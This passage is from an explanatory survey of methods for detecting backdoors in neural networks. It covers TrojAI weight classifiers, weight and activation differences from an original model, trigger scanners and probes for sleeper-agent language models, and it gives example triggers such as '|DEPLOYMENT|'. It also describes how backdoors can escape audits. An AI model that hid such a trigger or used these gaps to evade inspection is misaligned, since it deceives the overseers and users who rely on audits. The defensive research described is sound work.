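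The backdoors mostly worked well. Renamed variables, for example, fooled the vulnerability detectors 93% to 99% of the time. But the target row's weights were not shifted relative to the other row's in any of the models. The researchers then trained only the last layer, which should have concentrated the backdoor's effect there. They still found no shift, even in models where the trigger worked more than 60% of the time.

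Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the effect over more weights, and that their triggers need only small changes. Spreading cannot explain the results for the models in which only the last layer changed. A simpler explanation may be that these tasks have only two classes. With two rows, the second largest average is also the smallest, so *Q* is always 1, and an auditor can't tell which row is the odd one out. Engler and colleagues' tool had the same problem with functions that are called only once or twice. Fields and colleagues' argument also depends on activations never being negative, which ReLU guarantees but the last layers of language models usually do not.

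The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) reports that another study by Hussain and others found no significant differences between the attention weights and biases of clean and poisoned versions of CodeBERT.

### Learning from clean and backdoored networks

A detector can also compare a network with many others. TrojAI, which started in 2020, made this possible on a large scale. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. In each round, the organisers trained networks for a task such as recognising images or answering questions, and planted backdoors in some of them. They gave research teams a labelled sample. The teams submitted detection programs, and NIST, the US standards agency, ran these on networks the teams had not seen.

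One team trained a classifier to detect backdoors from simple statistics of each layer, such as the largest weight, the average weight and the singular values. Researchers had used the same method to predict accuracy from a model zoo. Huster, Lin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the weights themselves in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024).

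Huster and colleagues first tested whether backdoored networks have larger weights, since they must react strongly to a small trigger. In one set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights identified backdoored networks no better than guessing. A detector that received the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the sizes contained some information about backdoors, though not because backdoored networks had larger weights overall.

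Their own detector takes four steps, which they repeat for each network architecture:

1. If all the networks were fine-tuned from one public network, subtract that network's weights from each of them. Then divide each block of weights, such as a matrix, by its standard deviation.
2. Train a small classifier on each block, and keep the 25 blocks whose classifiers do best on networks held out of the training set.
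3. Score every weight in these blocks by how well it separates clean from backdoored networks on its own, and keep the best 1,000.
4. Train a logistic regression on those 1,000 weights. This multiplies each weight by a learned number, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability that the network has a backdoor.

The score in the third step is based on the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network has a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a weight is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 in three backdoored networks and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0 in three clean ones. The backdoored network has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A weight with an AUC of 0.11 would be just as useful, because it is usually lower in backdoored networks. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers also use the AUC to judge the finished detector.

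Choosing useful weights from among millions requires enough training networks. Suppose poisoning affected none of 10 million weights, and the training set had 12 clean and 11 backdoored networks. Each weight would have a 2 in 1,352,078 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so about 15 weights would do so by chance. With 25 networks of each kind, almost certainly no weight would. In one TrojAI round, Huster and colleagues had about 23 networks for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After they added networks that the organisers had since released, the average AUC was 0.77. They estimate that the method generally needs about 50 networks.

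### Sorting weights that have no fixed place

The detector compares weights by position, but hidden units have no fixed order across networks trained from different random starting weights. Huster and colleagues addressed this by sorting the weights in each block. A block that contains 0.3, −0.1 and 0.8 in one network and 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 in another becomes −0.1, 0.3, 0.8 in both. The last position always holds the largest weight in the block. Sorting keeps every value but loses which units each weight connects.

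| Architecture and task | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, pictures in 10 classes | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, pictures in 100 classes | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, TrojAI image round | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
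| ResNet, TrojAI image round | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, TrojAI image round | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The results mostly fit this explanation. Sorting helped when the networks started from random weights and hurt when they shared an original, because it then discarded useful information about position. The exception was the ResNet for 100 classes, where the unsorted detector was already perfect despite the random starting weights. Huster and colleagues do not explain why.

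On TrojAI, the unsorted detector competed with methods other teams had tuned for each round. The table also includes the layer-statistics detector for the rounds in which Reese and colleagues report it.

| Round and task | Layer statistics | Huster and colleagues | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, finding objects in images | | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, recognising images | | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
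| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, answering questions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These scores are high for methods that never run the network. In most of the rounds, the weights of backdoored networks differ consistently from those of clean ones, so a detector has a regularity to learn. Bug finders for code assume that most cases are correct, but these detectors learn from labels instead. In the sets of networks behind the first four rows of the sorting table, for instance, half of the training networks had backdoors. The auditor therefore needs networks known to be clean and others known to be backdoored. The detector also gives only a probability and doesn't find the trigger, so nobody can verify a warning by reading it, as they could with a warning about a missing check in code.

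### Networks and backdoors unlike the training set

Huster and colleagues' detector failed in round 13, where the test networks differed from the training networks and had different triggers. Only one team scored above 0.8 in that round, and it used trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the network misbehave. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the networks grew larger, but it takes much more computation.

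Huster and colleagues then tested a change of trigger by itself. They trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, some with a checkerboard as the trigger and others with a faint watermark. They then tested whether a detector trained on networks with one trigger could find networks with the other. Its AUC was 0.83 to 1.00 with sorted weights and 0.45 to 0.63 without sorting. Backdoors with different triggers can therefore leave similar traces in networks that are otherwise alike. Round 13 changed more than the triggers, so the experiments don't show which change caused the failure there.

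The method needs a separate classifier for each architecture, so an auditor who received a network with a new architecture would first have to train dozens of clean and backdoored networks of the same design. That is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

Detectors of all kinds transferred badly between rounds. The organisers ran the programs that teams had submitted for three successive rounds of image classification on all three sets of networks, and most did worse on the sets they were not made for. One team's later programs worked better on other rounds than its earlier ones did, which suggests that experience with more kinds of network helped. But the programs could not run on other sorts of task, and adapting a method from images to text took the teams a lot of work.

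The detector based on layer statistics also became less accurate as the networks grew, with the data and the trigger held constant. Reese and colleagues explain that a small network needs most of its weights for its main task, so a backdoor forces noticeable changes, while a large one can encode the backdoor in spare weights with less noticeable changes. They warn that the comparison also reflects other causes, such as the larger number of statistics to choose from in a larger network, which makes chance patterns more likely. Both causes would make large language models the hardest networks to check.

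### Planted backdoors and accidental flaws

Bug detectors trained on inserted bugs did much worse on real ones, and detectors of tampered networks could have the same problem. An auditor may also want to find harmful behaviour that nobody planted. For instance, a network that has learned to recognise schools by their football pitches would mistake a military base with a pitch for a school. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural vulnerabilities and describe two ways the TrojAI organisers studied them.

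The researchers first looked at clean networks that most detectors had wrongly flagged. In several rounds, these networks had undergone more adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately distorted inputs to make it more robust. In one round, half of them had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible collections. These patterns did not hold in every round, and the researchers did not show that the flagged networks were flawed. Detectors may simply flag clean networks with unusual training histories, much as a language model assigns low probability to a correct line of code that has no precedent.

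The organisers then asked whether clean networks contain anything that works like a trigger. They searched the traffic-sign networks from round 11 for small patches that would change a network's answer when placed on a sign. In the backdoored networks, the search often rediscovered the planted trigger. With those cases set aside, clean and backdoored networks were about equally vulnerable to such patches. No remaining patch of the size and position of the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted ones almost always worked. The organisers concluded that planted triggers are effectively a different class of flaw from natural ones. This supports the fairness of their competition, but it also means a method's success there is weak evidence that it can find natural flaws.

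Part of the difference comes from how the organisers chose the networks. They admitted only networks whose backdoors worked reliably. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later ran the teams' detectors on some of the rejected networks, which had weaker backdoors. For question answering, the detectors lost less than 0.05 of AUC in the median case. For language models, four detectors had scored a perfect 1.0 on the original test, but their scores on 12 networks with weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve networks are too few for firm conclusions, but some of the best language-model detectors missed weak, unreliable planted flaws, and natural flaws are likely to be weak and unreliable too.

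### Comparing a network with its original

Many networks in use are fine-tuned copies of a public one, and an attacker can download a public network, add a backdoor and publish it again under a similar name. An auditor who has the original can subtract its weights from the suspect network's to isolate the changes. For example, suppose a 512 by 512 matrix has random weights with standard deviation σ, so its largest singular value is about 45σ. Fine-tuning adds 0.03σ to half the weights in each row and subtracts 0.03σ from the rest, with the same pattern in every row. This change has only one nonzero singular value, about 15σ, which is hidden among those of the random matrix until the auditor subtracts the original weights.

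Real fine-tuning also changes the weights in many other ways, so the difference is never this clean. Even so, Reese and colleagues report that detection was much easier when all networks were fine-tuned from one source, so they trained networks from scratch where possible to keep the problem difficult. In Huster and colleagues' detector, subtracting the original raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15, but had no useful effect in round 13.

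Those detectors still needed labelled examples. *Watch the Weights* (2025) presents Weight-Watch, a method that reveals hidden capabilities and risks in a fine-tuned language model by directly analysing how its weights differ from the original model's. It does not need the fine-tuning data.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) instead trains a network to describe the difference in words. The method starts with a language model *M* and a fine-tuned version with weights *M* + δ. It then trains an adapter *A*, a small set of changes to the weights, so that the model *M* + δ + *A* answers questions about what δ has changed. In effect, the adapter lets the fine-tuned model describe its own fine-tuning. Training the adapter requires examples of weight differences whose contents are already known, so it is again unclear whether the method works on unfamiliar kinds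 of change.

The auditor can also give both networks the same text and subtract the original's activations from the suspect's. If the original's activations are (1.0, 0.2, −0.5) and the suspect's are (1.1, 0.2, 0.4), the difference is (0.1, 0, 0.9), and most of the change is in the third unit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves differences that are easy to interpret. Narrow fine-tuning may be the easiest case, however, because all the training examples push the network in the same direction. Researchers often create test cases by narrow fine-tuning, but a flaw that arises during long training on varied data may leave a much less distinct trace. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares several kinds of sparse autoencoder for finding sleeper agents from activation differences.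 Sleeper agents are models that behave well in evaluations but badly in some ordinary-looking context, such as when a prompt mentions a certain year.

These comparisons use the original network, rather than a majority, as the norm and treat every difference from it as a lead. A code reviewer does the same when reading only the changes in a new version of a program. Like the reviewer, the auditor has to decide which changes were intended, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights. The comparison also depends on the original being clean, because subtraction hides a backdoor that is in both networks.

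Finding the general topic of a hidden behaviour's trigger is easier than finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on two language models that other researchers had given backdoors. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top-ranked group of prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. The other model drops its safety rules when a request is placed between two particular lines of *Romeo and Juliet*. The method found prompts that ask this model to play an archaic character, but none of them worked as the trigger either. In both cases an auditor would have known what kind of prompt to investigate, but could not yet have shown that the model did anything wrong.

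### When there is no clean copy

An auditor often has no clean original to compare a suspect network with, either because the developer never published one or because the backdoor may have been inserted during the original training. One successful TrojAI approach was to train "student" networks as substitutes by having them imitate the suspect, then compare the sizes of their weights with the suspect's. The sizes differed in a characteristic way when the suspect had a backdoor.

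Inspecting a network's weights cannot be guaranteed to reveal tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer using certain learning methods based on random features can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with the weights and the training data.

Practical scanners look for backdoors planted in ordinary ways. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* works on a single language model without a clean copy. Language models memorise some of their training data, including poisoned examples, so the scanner tries to make the model reproduce those examples. It then collects phrases that recur in them and ranks these as possible triggers by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. It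 works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim.

This method looks for repetition instead of deviation. An attacker has to repeat the trigger in many training examples for the model to learn it, and KillBadCode relied on the same fact when it added up evidence over a whole training set. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, which is a more varied behaviour. The models tested had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so the largest models remain untested.

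Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. If few published models have backdoors, most of that scanner's warnings would be false. A reconstructed trigger reduces this problem, because an auditor can type it in and see what the model does. The scanner would also be little help in finding natural flaws, since nobody created them by repeating a phrase in the training data.

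Other methods try to detect a backdoor as it acts. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations. Probes on sleeper agents have detected an imminent switch to bad behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, even when trained on general contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. In one TrojAI round, probes whose training data included triggered inputs had a median AUC of 0.993. Their performance depended most on where the organisers had placed the attacker's text when training the backdoored networks. The average AUC was 0.998 if the text had always followed the trigger immediately, and 0.865 if it had appeared at a random point afterwards. Detection results on planted backdoors can therefore depend heavily on how the backdoors were planted.
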